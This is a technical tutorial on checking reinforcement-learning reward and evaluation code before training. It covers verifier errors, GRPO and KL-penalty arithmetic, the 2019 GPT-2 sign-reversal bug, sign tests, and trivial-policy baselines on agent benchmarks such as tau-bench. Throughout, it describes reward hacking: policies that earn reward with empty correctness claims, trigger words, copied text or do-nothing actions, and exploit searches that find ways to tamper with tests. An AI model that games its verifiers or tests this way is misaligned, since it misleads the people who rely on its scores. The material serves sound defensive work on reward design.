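# Sanity-checking reward and evaluation code before training begins

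## What reward code computes and how its errors reach a trained model

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called a policy, by scoring its attempts at a task. The policy takes a situation or prompt and produces an action or answer. It might steer a simulated car, or it might be a language model that answers mathematics problems. Separate software gives each attempt a number, and the training algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring attempts become more frequent.

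Reward code is all the software between the policy's output and the quantity that training maximizes. For a model that answers questions, this code finds the answer in the output, checks whether it is correct, and applies bonuses and penalties. The verifier is the part that checks correctness. It may be a short program, a suite of tests, or a second language model acting as judge. The return is the total reward for one complete attempt. A written answer usually gets a single reward at its end, so its return equals that reward.

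The training algorithm receives no information about the task except the reward. It can't tell what the code was meant to reward, so an error in the code becomes part of what the policy learns. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) built deliberately faulty verifiers and used simple search procedures to find outputs that they rewarded. On arithmetic questions, one search reached an average reward of 0.97, but a stricter verifier accepted only 15% of the same outputs. Ray argues that developers can measure such faults before training by running the verifier on outputs whose correctness is already known, at a small fraction of the cost of a training run.

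### From one answer to one update

Suppose the prompt is "A bag holds three red and three blue marbles. What is the chance of drawing a red one?" and the answer key contains 1/2. The policy randomly samples eight answers from its distribution over texts, so they differ, and one ends with 0.5.

The reward code first has to find the final answer in the model's reasoning. A common rule takes the contents of the last box, which models create with a typesetting command to mark their conclusion. A looser rule, listed as a bug in Ray's collection, accepts the first matching number anywhere in the text, so a response that mentions the right value early but wrongly concludes that the answer is 2/3 can earn full reward.

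Next, the verifier compares the answer with the reference. If it matches strings instead of doing algebra, it treats 0.5 and 1/2 as different answers. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), cites an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer, depending on the configuration.

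The code then combines the terms. Correctness might count 1 and use of the box 0.1, with a deduction for excessive length. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary that lacked a line break in the expected place. A person types every weight and minus sign at this stage, and a wrong one raises no error message.

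Many recipes also hold the policy near the model it started from. They do this with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In the version of Ziegler and colleagues the reward becomes

R = r − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here r is the reward before the penalty, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives answer y on prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability for that answer, and β scales the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training has doubled the probability of an answer, the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) is about 0.69. At β = 0.1, the paper's setting for news summaries, that answer loses about 0.07 of reward.

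GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a training algorithm common among reasoning models, puts the penalty elsewhere. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, subtracts it in the training loss and leaves the reward alone. The algorithm then scores each answer against the others in its group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

A is the answer's advantage. If the verifier accepts one of the eight marble answers and rejects seven, the accepted one gets +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If it accepts six, each of those gets +0.58. The update raises the probability of every token (word or word fragment) in answers with positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in the rest. When the verifier judges only the final answer, nothing checks the reasoning, so if it accepts a wrong answer, every token that led to that answer gets the full advantage.

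If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing, whether the answers were all right or all wrong. Scale drops out too. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that the advantages stay the same under shifts and rescalings of the rewards. This has an awkward consequence for small bonuses. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and just one of them uses the box, for 0.1. That answer gets +2.65, exactly what a lone correct answer would have got. A term that looks negligible in the code can run the whole update on problems the policy cannot yet solve. (Some variants of GRPO drop the division by the standard deviation, and there the bonus stays small.)

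### The objective and its optimum

With the KL penalty included, training tries to maximize

expected r − β · KL(π, π₀)

For a single prompt, the distribution that does this best has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x,y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities again sum to one. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's own answers, so an answer gains probability if its factor is above that average and loses probability if it is below. GRPO aims for the same effect in small steps, using the group's mean reward as the average. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets the procedure as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

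The same formula can be used to work out the effect of a faulty verifier. On some hard problem, the starting model writes a correct answer once in a thousand tries, and once in a hundred it writes only a claim that its answer is correct. The verifier gives both a reward of 1 and everything else 0. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies both probabilities by e¹⁰, about 22,000, before rescaling. The optimal policy makes the empty claim 90.5% of the time and solves the problem 9% of the time. Average reward exceeds 0.99. Real accuracy has also risen ninetyfold, so a team that looks only at accuracy might be satisfied.

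The empty claim is an exploit, an output that earns reward without doing the task. It was ten times as common as the correct answer before training and still is afterward, because rewarding two outputs equally doesn't change their relative frequency. The damage therefore depends on how often the starting model produces each output, as well as on the verifier.

The formula is more reliable for predicting which way training will push a policy than where the policy will end up. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for one known reward and found their policies well short of it after two million samples, though longer training closed most of the gap. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO has a different optimum because its normalization and its form of the penalty change how the reward and starting model combine. Some runs have no KL penalty. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used none in *Which Loopholes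 Get Found?*, where they trained a small language model against judges with measured flaws. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective pulls the policy back toward ordinary text. Korbak and Perez argue that plain reward maximization makes a language model collapse into a degenerate distribution. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model for positive sentiment without the penalty, its samples included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

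### False positives and false negatives

A verifier can accept a wrong output, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects.

If a verifier's errors are random, their effect on learning depends on one number, J, which is 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, a wrong answer earns 0.1 on average and a correct one earns 0.8. J is the difference between these averages, 0.7 in this case and 1 for a perfect verifier. When J is 0, the averages are equal and the policy can't learn from the reward which answers are correct. When J is negative, wrong answers earn more on average, so the policy learns to produce them.

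Real errors are seldom random, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. Two results in their survey support this. In one, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72% on a standard mathematics test, against 76% with clean rewards. In the other, the verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A policy can learn to trigger the second kind of error by writing "python", but it has no way to cause a random flip.

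Some systematic false positives are less dangerous. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines wrong solutions that pass incomplete unit tests, which are small programs that run a candidate solution on sample inputs. These solutions look like honest attempts and share no trick that a policy could learn. Gupta and Joshi report that the leaky tests inflated the training reward by about eight points but barely changed accuracy on held-out problems.

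False negatives mostly slow learning and lower final performance, but policies also adapt to them. In one experiment in the survey, the checker rejected correct answers written in English, and the policy began answering in Chinese.

The kind of verifier partly determines whether it errs by rejecting correct answers or accepting wrong ones. Rule-based answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. Judge models tend to accept wrong answers, and one accepted a third of the wrong answers on a standard test set. Unit tests also tend to accept too much, unless a language model wrote them, in which case they often reject even the reference solution, which is known to be correct. A team should therefore worry first about correct answers that score zero if it uses a rule-based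 checker, and about wrong answers that score one if it uses a judge model.

### Implementation errors and specification gaps

Faults in reward code also have different origins, and the origin determines which checks can find them. An implementation error occurs when the code does not do what its author intended. A specification gap occurs when the code does exactly what its author specified, but the specification leaves out something people wanted.

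An implementation error flipped the sign of the reward in one of the 2019 runs of Ziegler and colleagues. *CoTrace* (2026), on training agents that work in a computer's command line, describes another. A chain of faults in the prompt-building code, upstream of the verifier, had removed every mention of the submission action, so the policy never learned how to submit its work. With nothing submitted, every episode scored zero, and every advantage was therefore zero. The model appeared too weak, and a larger token budget did not help. Rewards appeared once the developers had rebuilt the prompt and corrected the working directory.

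The work by Ziegler and colleagues also had a specification gap. They told the people who compared summaries to penalize inaccuracy, but did not tell them to penalize copying. The code had no errors, but the trained model copied whole sentences from its source, 98% of the time on news articles. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) found similar gaps throughout published rewards for self-driving cars. One reward penalized lane changes, presumably because good drivers make few, and so discouraged the car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

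*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines the idea precisely. It calls the reward as written the proxy and the reward actually wanted the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot's owner values three rooms equally, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. The proxy therefore scores cleaning the attic 1 and cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen 0, while the true reward scores them 1 and 2.

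Ordinary software tests compare code with its author's intention, so they can catch a flipped sign, a broken extraction rule or a parser that crashes on an empty string. They cannot catch a specification gap, because their expected values come from the same incomplete description as the code. Finding a gap requires a judgment from outside that description: a person's ranking of complete outcomes, the score of a policy that plainly does no work, or an exploit that a search finds and a person recognizes as cheating. A better verifier does not remove the need for that judgment. Gupta and Joshi describe a medical training run in which a strong judge applied written grading criteria. The judge's error rate did not drift upward, but judges working without the criteria preferred the untrained model on 78% of prompts.

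### Evaluation code

Evaluation code scores a finished model on a benchmark, and the same code often computes the reward during training. For example, the tests of MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, have also served as a training reward. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests accept 15% of sampled programs that an extended set rejects. On inspection, about half of those programs were wrong. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, a persistent attacker found a patch that passed despite being known to be incorrect.

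A flaw in a benchmark's tests makes its scores misleading. When training uses the same tests, the policy can also learn to exploit the flaw. Reward and benchmark score then rise together, so comparing them no longer reveals the problem and can make it look like real improvement. Knox and colleagues intend their checks for performance metrics as well as rewards. The checks below also apply to metrics without changes, except for the two that involve a policy about to enter training.

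The table lists the checks roughly in order of increasing effort. Later checks depend on earlier ones, since an exploit search reveals little if the reward has the wrong sign. The last row covers runs whose reward stays at zero. It follows *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook (Verma, 2026), which recommends first checking the spread of rewards within groups, answer extraction and the format reward.

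| Check, in order | What it needs | Fault it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test the sign of each term | A few plainly good and plainly bad outputs | Implementation errors: flipped signs, penalties that pay |
| 2. Score trivial policies, which do nothing, guess, repeat one answer or copy the input | The tasks and the reward code; no trained model | Reward for no work, often from a specification gap |
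| 3. Score reference solutions | Outputs known to be correct | False negatives: broken extraction, wrong answer keys, faulty tests |
| 4. Rank hand-built outcomes | Complete attempts and a person's ordering of them | Specification gaps: missing terms, badly chosen weights |
| 5. Feed in malformed and degenerate outputs, such as an empty string or a lone symbol | A list of such outputs | False positives and crashes in the parser or judge |
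| 6. Search for exploits | A capable model and many queries to the verifier | False positives that nobody thought to list; ways to tamper with the tests |
| 7. Predict which flaws training will exploit | Samples from the starting policy and the verifier's false-positive rate for each kind of output | Which known flaw the policy will probably reach first |
| 8. Make a short trial run | The complete training set-up | Faults between components: truncated answers, missing instructions, groups with identical rewards |

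## Checking signs: the 2019 bug and the tests that would catch it

The best-known case of a reversed reward happened at OpenAI, where Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books. In one task, the continuations were supposed to be cheerful. Software can't easily measure cheerfulness, so paid labelers read four continuations at a time and picked the best. A separate network, the reward model, learned from these choices to score continuations, and its scores were the reward.

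The labelers' instructions were to choose the most positive and happy continuation. They were to treat any continuation with sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative and never choose it, even if its attitude was positive.

A refactor, meant to reorganize the code without changing what it computed, introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model now optimized for negative sentiment but still wrote natural language. Labelers had given explicit text the lowest ratings, so the model soon produced nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it finished.

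The proposed remedy was a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which any assembly-line worker can pull to stop the line. It would have let any labeler stop a training run, which they can't do through their normal task. A labeler who sees four explicit continuations still has to pick one, and the reward model can't learn from that choice that all four are bad, because its training loss depends only on the differences between the four scores. But a cord works only after bad output has appeared and only if someone is reading it, and when a program computes the reward, there may be no labelers at all.

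### The missing code and the retellings

Neither the paper nor OpenAI's blog post, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), which describes the bug in almost the same words, shows the faulty code. The team released code only for runs that collect all their labels before the policy starts training. The story of the cord suggests that labelers were seeing samples during this run, so the released code may not cover it.

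Popular retellings add details that the original account doesn't include. In January 2024, a user called Writer posted a video script about the incident on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the script, one researcher makes a typo before going home for the night, plausibly by deleting a minus sign. The labelers then try and fail to correct the model, and every bad rating makes it worse. Ziegler and colleagues attribute the bug to a refactor. They don't mention a typo, a lone researcher or a deleted character, and they don't describe how the labelers reacted. Writer acknowledges that OpenAI never revealed the details. The script's feedback loop is possible, since new labels could have helped the reward model predict what people disliked, but choices among four equally explicit texts would have added little information.

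There is also a puzzle in the original account. With the penalty included, the reward should be R = r − β·log(π/π₀). If both signs flip, R becomes −r + β·log(π/π₀), and the model earns reward for moving away from ordinary text. That should have produced gibberish. The likeliest explanation is that the bug reached the penalty twice, once in the penalty term and once more when the sign of the whole expression changed:

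R = −( r + β·log(π/π₀) ) = −r − β·log(π/π₀)

The reward is now reversed and the penalty is back to normal. This reading also explains the paper's remark that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text, since flipping all of R, including the penalty, would do that. Writer explains the incident the same way. The explanation is still a reconstruction, and nobody outside the team can check it against the code.

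### Four combinations of signs

A small example shows why the reversed reward was so effective. Suppose the starting model writes only three kinds of continuation: neutral 90% of the time, cheerful 9% and explicit 1%. Their rewards are 0, +2 and −4, and β is 0.5. The formula for the optimal policy gives the shares in the table. Reversing the reward while the penalty still works changes the factor exp(r/β) in that formula to exp(−r/β).

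| Continuation | Starting probability | Reward r | Weight, correct sign | Final share | Weight, reversed sign | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 15% | 0.90 | 3% |
| Cheerful | 0.09 | +2 | 4.91 | 85% | 0.0016 | 0.005% |
| Explicit | 0.01 | −4 | 0.000003 | 0.00006% | 29.8 | 97% |

Explicit text starts out one-ninth as common as cheerful text, yet the reversed run favors it more heavily than the correct run favors cheerful text, because its score of −4 is larger in magnitude than cheerful text's +2. The labelers' strict rule against explicit content, meant as a safeguard, made that content the highest-scoring target once the sign was reversed.

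The working penalty did little to prevent this. In the team's sentiment runs, the code adjusted β to hold the KL divergence at about 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the starting model writes a certain kind of text with probability p, a policy that writes only that kind needs a divergence of log(1/p). Ten nats is therefore enough for a policy to write only a kind of text that the starting model produces once in 22,000 attempts. The reversed policy in the example uses only 4.3 nats.

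The penalty does prevent gibberish. GPT-2 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,257. For tokens picked at random, the starting model's log-probability averages −10.8 or lower per token, so a string of 24 typically has a log-probability of about −260 or less. A policy that always wrote one such string would incur a penalty of about 0.5 × 260, or 130. No reward between −4 and +4 could offset that, so fluent text scores higher whichever sign r has.

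If the KL term has the wrong sign, the 130 becomes a bonus. Training then maximizes

expected r + β · KL(π, π₀)

The KL divergence is a convex function of the policy's probabilities, so a mixture of two policies never has a higher objective value than the better of the two. The objective is therefore maximized by a policy that always gives the same answer y, where it equals r(y) + β·log(1/π₀(y)). The best y is the string that is least probable under the starting model, and the reward only affects the choice between strings that are about equally improbable.

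| Reward | KL term | What training maximizes | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Penalty | expected r − β·KL | Mostly cheerful text |
| Reversed | Penalty | −expected r − β·KL | Fluent explicit text |
| Correct | Bonus | expected r + β·KL | One improbable string, repeated |
| Reversed | Bonus | −expected r + β·KL | One improbable string, repeated |

Ziegler and colleagues published no samples from a run with a KL bonus, but the run that produced the "These These These" gibberish is similar, with a correct reward and no KL term. The reward was the log odds that a text was positive, according to a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The model responded to passages about a love affair, a quarrel over a dress and an exploded aircraft with nearly the same string of words. Its average score was about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive. When the team added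 a bonus for varied output, the model produced a different kind of gibberish with about the same score. Since removing the KL penalty was enough to cause this, rewarding divergence is unlikely to do better.

A developer would notice gibberish in the first sample, but the reversed reward with a working penalty is much harder to spot from a dashboard. In the example, the average reward computed by the faulty code climbs from −0.14 to 3.88, which looks like successful training, and the divergence looks ordinary too. If the software also logs the reward model's raw score before any other code changes it, the fault becomes visible because that score falls while the total rises.

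The symptoms of a reversed reward also depend on the starting policy. In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum discussion of the bug, one commenter reports having trained on a negated objective by mistake many times, and expects that a system trained from scratch would fail to learn. A pretrained language model can already write fluent text of nearly every kind, so training on a reversed reward only has to select the worst of it.

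According to *Lecture 10* of the online textbook RLHF Book, developers now tend to use a small fixed β, and many recipes for training reasoning models drop the KL term entirely. Those recipes have no penalty to keep text natural, but a model trained with a sign-reversed verifier may still write natural text. With its sign reversed, a perfect verifier rewards every wrong answer. The starting model usually produces plenty of ordinary wrong answers, so the policy can reach full reward with fluent, plausible mistakes.

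### Where reversals come from

Many reversals start with a disagreement about whether a number should go up or down. Control engineers often minimize a cost, such as a robot's distance from its target, while reinforcement learning maximizes a reward. If someone passes the distance to the training code without a minus sign, the robot is trained to move away from its target. The same mistake can happen with error rates, running times and edit distances, which programmers are used to treating as scores even though lower values are better.

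The optimizer adds a second change of direction. Most training software minimizes a loss, so code that wants to maximize an objective has to hand over its negative. Even careful authors slip here. Ziegler and colleagues print the following formula as the loss for their reward model, where b is the continuation that the labeler chose:

loss(r) = E[ log( exp r(x, y_b) / Σᵢ exp r(x, yᵢ) ) ]

The fraction is the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeler's choice, so its logarithm should increase during training. A programmer who copied the printed formula and minimized it would drive the chosen text's score below the others. The team's reward models worked, so their code presumably had the minus sign that the paper lacks.

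The KL term is especially easy to get wrong because its correct sign depends on where it appears. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes implementations that put the term in the reward from those that use it directly as a loss. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used in the 2019 experiments.) The term needs a minus sign in the reward, which training maximizes, and a plus sign in the loss, which training minimizes. If someone moves the term from one to the other without changing its sign, as can easily happen in a refactor, the penalty for divergence becomes a bonus.

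Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a guide to OpenAI's released code, contains another missing sign. It explains that the KL term discourages the policy from departing from the original model, but it gives the term as beta * kl and adds it to the score. In its three-token example, the log-probabilities under the new policy differ from the original ones by −0.3315, −0.0426 and +0.6351, which sum to 0.261, and the reward model's score is 0.4. With the guide's initial β of 0.15, the total should be 0.4 − 0.039 = 0.361, but the printed formula gives 0.439. Hugging Face's own runs matched OpenAI's learning curves very closely, so the error is probably only in the text.

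A score taken from a classifier can have the wrong sign if the code mixes up the order of the classifier's outputs. A two-way sentiment classifier returns one number for "negative" and one for "positive", and you can't tell from the numbers which is which. The log odds of "negative" are exactly minus the log odds of "positive", so if the code reads the wrong column, every text's score changes sign, and a text that deserves +8 gets −8.

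Preference data can go wrong in a similar way. Each record usually holds a chosen answer and a rejected one, and a reward model learns to score the chosen one higher. If a loading script swaps the two columns, the model learns to prefer the answers people rejected. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons won't reveal this if the same script loaded them, because their labels are reversed too. A model that agrees with people 30% of the time will appear to agree 70% of the time. If the script swaps the answers in only some of the pairs, for example because the labeling page shuffled them and nobody mapped the clicks back to the original order, the training signal weakens, and it disappears when half the pairs are swapped.

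A penalty can also turn into a bonus without a sign error in the line that sets it. The 2019 code gave a fixed score of −1 to text without the expected line break or period, which is a penalty only if other texts score above −1. The code rescaled the reward model so that its scores on the starting model's output had mean 0 and variance 1, which put −1 at one standard deviation below average. Without that step, if the reward model's typical score had been −3, text without the line break or period would have scored higher than typical text.

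### Tests on the score

The basic test checks that a plainly good output gets a higher reward than a plainly bad one. The difference in quality should be extreme, because the ranking of an ordinary pair is weak evidence about the sign. In the paper, two authors independently chose the best of four continuations and agreed only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. A person should also type in the pair and its correct order by hand, so that the test bypasses the loading script, which may have caused the fault.

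For the 2019 task, testing a warm greeting and an explicit sentence would have been enough to catch the bug. Before training, the policy is identical to the starting model, so the KL term is zero. With the rewards from the example, correct code gives +2 for the greeting and −4 for the explicit sentence, while the reversed code gives −2 and +4. The comparison needs no training and takes seconds once the reward model exists.

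Developers should run this test on each term separately as well as on the total. For each term, they change only the feature it measures and hold everything else constant. For example, they compare the same answer with and without its box, or a correct solution with and without padding that makes it too long. The total needs its own comparison because two reversals can cancel. If the reconstruction of the 2019 bug is right, the reward model's score would have passed on its own, since the reversal came later, but the KL term would have failed. In the total, the good text would have scored below the bad one, but greater divergence would still have lowered the reward, as it should.

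This combination has an unpleasant consequence. Suppose that a developer tests only the KL term, finds it reversed and corrects it. The outer minus sign is still there, so R becomes −r + β·log(π/π₀), and a run that would have produced fluent explicit text now produces gibberish. (This is arguably an improvement, since somebody will notice.)

The good output must score strictly higher than the bad one, so a tie counts as a failure. *GPT-2 Preference Learning*, a write-up on Gwern.net, describes a case where a user applied OpenAI's released code to music. The rule about missing periods was still active, and music notation doesn't end its phrases with periods, so every sample got −1. No sign was wrong, but the policy had nothing to learn from because good and bad music earned the same reward.

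Testing the KL term takes more care. At the start of training the policy and the starting model are identical, so every log ratio is zero and a test would pass even if the term had the wrong sign. The test needs policy probabilities that differ from the starting model's, and the easiest way to get them is to make them up. A library function such as PyTorch's *get_rewards_ppo* takes the scores, both sets of log-probabilities and the KL coefficient as plain arrays, so a test can call it without loading a model. If the policy's probability is double the starting model's and β is 0.1, as in the earlier example, the total should be 0.07 lower.

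The doubled probability matters because the log ratio of a single answer can be negative. Only the average log ratio over the policy's own samples has to be zero or more. In Hugging Face's example, two of the three tokens became less probable, and correct code gives those two a small positive reward. If a test uses an answer whose probability has fallen, the total will go up, and the test may report a fault in correct code.

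Existing tests may not check direction. The documentation for TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, includes an example for a component that adds a KL term to the reward. The example shifts the policy's parameters, which avoids zero log ratios, and then asserts that the new rewards differ from the old ones. The rewards would differ by the same amount if the sign were wrong, so the test would still pass. Asserting that the new rewards are lower would test the sign, provided that the chosen samples have a positive total log ratio.

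Runs that adjust β automatically need one more check. The 2019 controller raises β when the divergence is above its target and lowers it when the divergence is below:

β_new = β · (1 + 0.1 · e), where e = (KL − target)/target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

With a target of 6 nats and a measured divergence of 12, e reaches its limit of 0.2 and β should rise by 2%, from 0.15 to 0.153. If β falls instead, the controller's sign is reversed and it will loosen the penalty as the policy drifts. Even a correct controller can't fix a KL term with the wrong sign, because it responds to excessive divergence by raising β, which raises the bonus for diverging.

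### A test on the update

All of these tests can pass while training still pushes the policy in the wrong direction, because the sign may be flipped in the code that turns rewards into a loss. To catch that error, developers have to make one update and check the result.

In the smallest version of the test, the policy chooses between two answers. It consists of two adjustable numbers whose difference is the log odds of the first answer. Both numbers start at zero, so each answer has a probability of 50%. The first answer earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, and GRPO converts these rewards to advantages of +1 and −1. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 should raise the first number by 0.05 and lower the second by the same amount, which raises the first answer's probability to 52.5%. If the code minimizes where it should maximize, that probability falls to 47.5%.

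The same test works on the real model with two short answers to one prompt and a very small learning rate. The gap between the two log-probabilities must widen in favor of the better answer. The better answer's own probability will normally rise too, but it may not if the answers share most of their tokens, because a step that lowers the bad answer's probability can also lower the good one's. Answers with no tokens in common avoid this problem.

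This update cannot reveal a reversed KL term, again because the policy begins at the starting model, where the KL divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. To check the KL term separately, the developer moves the policy away from the starting model, gives every answer the same reward and takes one small step. Only the KL term drives this update, so the divergence must shrink if the term's sign is correct.

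That step also catches a term that has the right sign but, on average, no effect on the policy. Liu and colleagues argue that implementations in methods such as GRPO may follow principles meant for estimating the KL divergence as a number, although the term's role in a loss is to supply a gradient. For example, the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's own samples equals the KL divergence, but the average of its gradient over those samples is zero. Code that puts this log ratio directly into the loss can therefore report a sensible divergence while, on average, doing nothing to restrain the policy. A small test shows this reliably if it sums over all possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, because a handful of random samples can move the policy either way.

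These sign tests take little enough compute to rerun automatically after every refactor, and a refactor introduced the 2019 bug. They compare outputs that differ in one obvious respect, so they can't show whether the terms have sensible weights. A reward function may give every term the right sign and still score a polite wrong answer above a blunt correct one. Only ranking whole outcomes would expose that error.

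## Scoring policies that do nothing, guess or copy

Reward code can have every sign right and still reward a policy that does no work. To check for this, a developer writes several trivial policies, runs each on the real tasks with the full reward code, and compares its score with a floor. The floor is the score the policy would get if the code were correct, which is usually zero for doing nothing, or 25% for guessing among four options.

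The usual baseline policies take no action, act at random, give the same answer to every task, give every possible answer at once, or copy their input. Each takes a few lines of code. Baseline scores are best computed before looking at any results, because someone who has already seen 31% on a four-choice test, where random guessing averages 25%, can easily think of a reason for it.

### Computing the floor

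A policy that ignores the question has an expected accuracy of

Σ q(a) · p(a)

The sum is over the possible answers a, where q(a) is the probability that the policy gives answer a and p(a) is the share of tasks for which a is correct. It is a weighted average of the p(a), so it can't exceed the largest of them, and the best such policy always gives the answer that is most often correct. Guessing uniformly among k options scores 1/k, even if some options are correct more often than others.

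Suppose a test has 200 four-choice questions, and the correct answer is A 42 times, B 50 times, C 66 times and D 42 times. A policy that picks letters at random scores 25% on average, but one that always picks C scores 33%. If the number of options varies, the expected score from random guessing is the average of 1/k over the questions, where k is the number of options in each question. For example, it is 22.5% when half the questions have four options and half have five.

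The floor has to include every term in the reward. The table gives the floors for this test if a correct answer earns 1 and using the box earns 0.1.

| Trivial policy | Expected reward | Likely cause of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Empty output | 0 | The code falls back on a default letter when it finds no answer |
| Random letter in a box | 0.35, give or take 0.06 | The code accepts more than one letter per question |
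| Always C in a box | 0.43 | The test has a different key from the one the developer counted |
| All four letters in a box | 0.10 | The code only checks that the right letter appears somewhere |
| Copy of the question, no box | 0 | The code searches the whole output for the right option |

The last row matters because a multiple-choice prompt contains the correct option, so a verifier that searches the whole output for that option's text will accept every copy of the prompt. Scores below the floor can also reveal bugs. If random letters earn 0.10 instead of 0.35, the code is awarding the bonus but rejecting every answer.

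When answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, as on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a uniform guess is right once in a thousand times. A policy that always gives the same answer can score much higher. On a set of 30 problems, it scores 3.3% if it matches one answer. Answers to school word problems tend to be small numbers, but many have no upper limit, so a uniform guess isn't defined. The developer then has to find the floor by counting how often each answer occurs in the key. A tolerance also raises the floor. If the code accepts answers that are off by one, a uniform guess from 0 to 999 is right about three times in a thousand.

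These floors also affect training. When GRPO samples eight answers to a four-choice question that the policy can't solve, the chance of at least one lucky guess is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%. The update then reinforces the lucky answers and the reasoning that came with them. If the answer is an integer from 0 to 999, the chance is only 0.8%, and far fewer updates reward luck.

Developers should also compare each trivial policy with the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy earns 1 for each problem it solves, solves 5% of them, and loses 0.1 per answer to a length penalty. It earns −0.05 on average, while an empty output earns 0. Training would therefore push the policy toward empty outputs, even though every reward term has the correct sign and the empty output scores exactly at its floor.

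### Ten benchmarks for agents

The best evidence that trivial policies reveal real faults comes from Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They studied benchmarks for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as databases, browsers and command lines. They compiled 43 checks from published guidance, earlier bug reports and their own experience. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* lists these checks on a single sheet. One check is whether a benchmark reports results for trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. Others are whether an agent could pass by guessing or by listing every possible answer.

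They applied the list to ten open-source benchmarks, most of which leading AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025. Four involve programming (SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench and BIRD). The others cover cybersecurity (Cybench), machine learning (MLE-bench), research questions (GAIA), customer service (tau-bench), websites (WebArena) and desktop software (OSWorld). Seven had flaws in how they judged success, and seven had flaws in their tasks. Only GAIA's developers had published a score for a trivial agent, a plain search engine.

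In tau-bench, an agent talks to a customer simulated by a language model and reads and changes a company's records. At the end of each conversation, the code checks that the database is in the expected state and, for some tasks, that the agent's messages contain certain text. An agent that returned immediately without doing anything passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) and 6% of the online shop tasks.

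In *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, a talk about the study, co-author Kang describes a typical case. A customer asks to cancel a ticket and get a refund. A good agent looks up the booking, finds that the ticket is non-refundable and refuses. The database should therefore stay unchanged, and the task has no required text. An agent that never reads the request also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes too.

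A second trivial agent printed all the data it could reach. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks. That is only slightly more than the silent agent passed, because few tasks require both an unchanged database and specific text. In those tasks, the text can be as short as "4", and a dump of the whole database is almost certain to contain it.

Zhu and colleagues describe these flaws as overestimating performance by 38% and 40%, but that is too strong for a capable agent, which may have refused those refunds for the right reason and earned its passes. The 38% figure is the largest share of airline tasks that an agent could pass without earning it. This is still a serious problem, because many real agents scored below 38%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on the same 50 tasks, and GPT-5 passed 30%, o3 20% and DeepSeek R1 10%.

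R1 passed five tasks, so it failed at least 14 of the 19 that the silent agent passed, assuming the scoring code was the same. An agent can fail one of those tasks only by changing the database or crashing. If someone had trained R1 on this reward, the easiest way to improve would probably have been to stop using the tools.

The benchmark's measure of reliability makes the problem worse. It is the probability that an agent passes a task in all of k attempts, which falls as k grows if the agent's results vary between attempts. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each task would pass all of four independent attempts only 13% of the time. The silent agent gets the same result every time, so its score stays at 38%.

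Doing nothing also passed 4.4% of WebArena's tasks. Some of those tasks have no valid answer, and the judge model accepted an empty reply to them. (Other degenerate strings can fool judge models as well, a separate problem with its own tests.)

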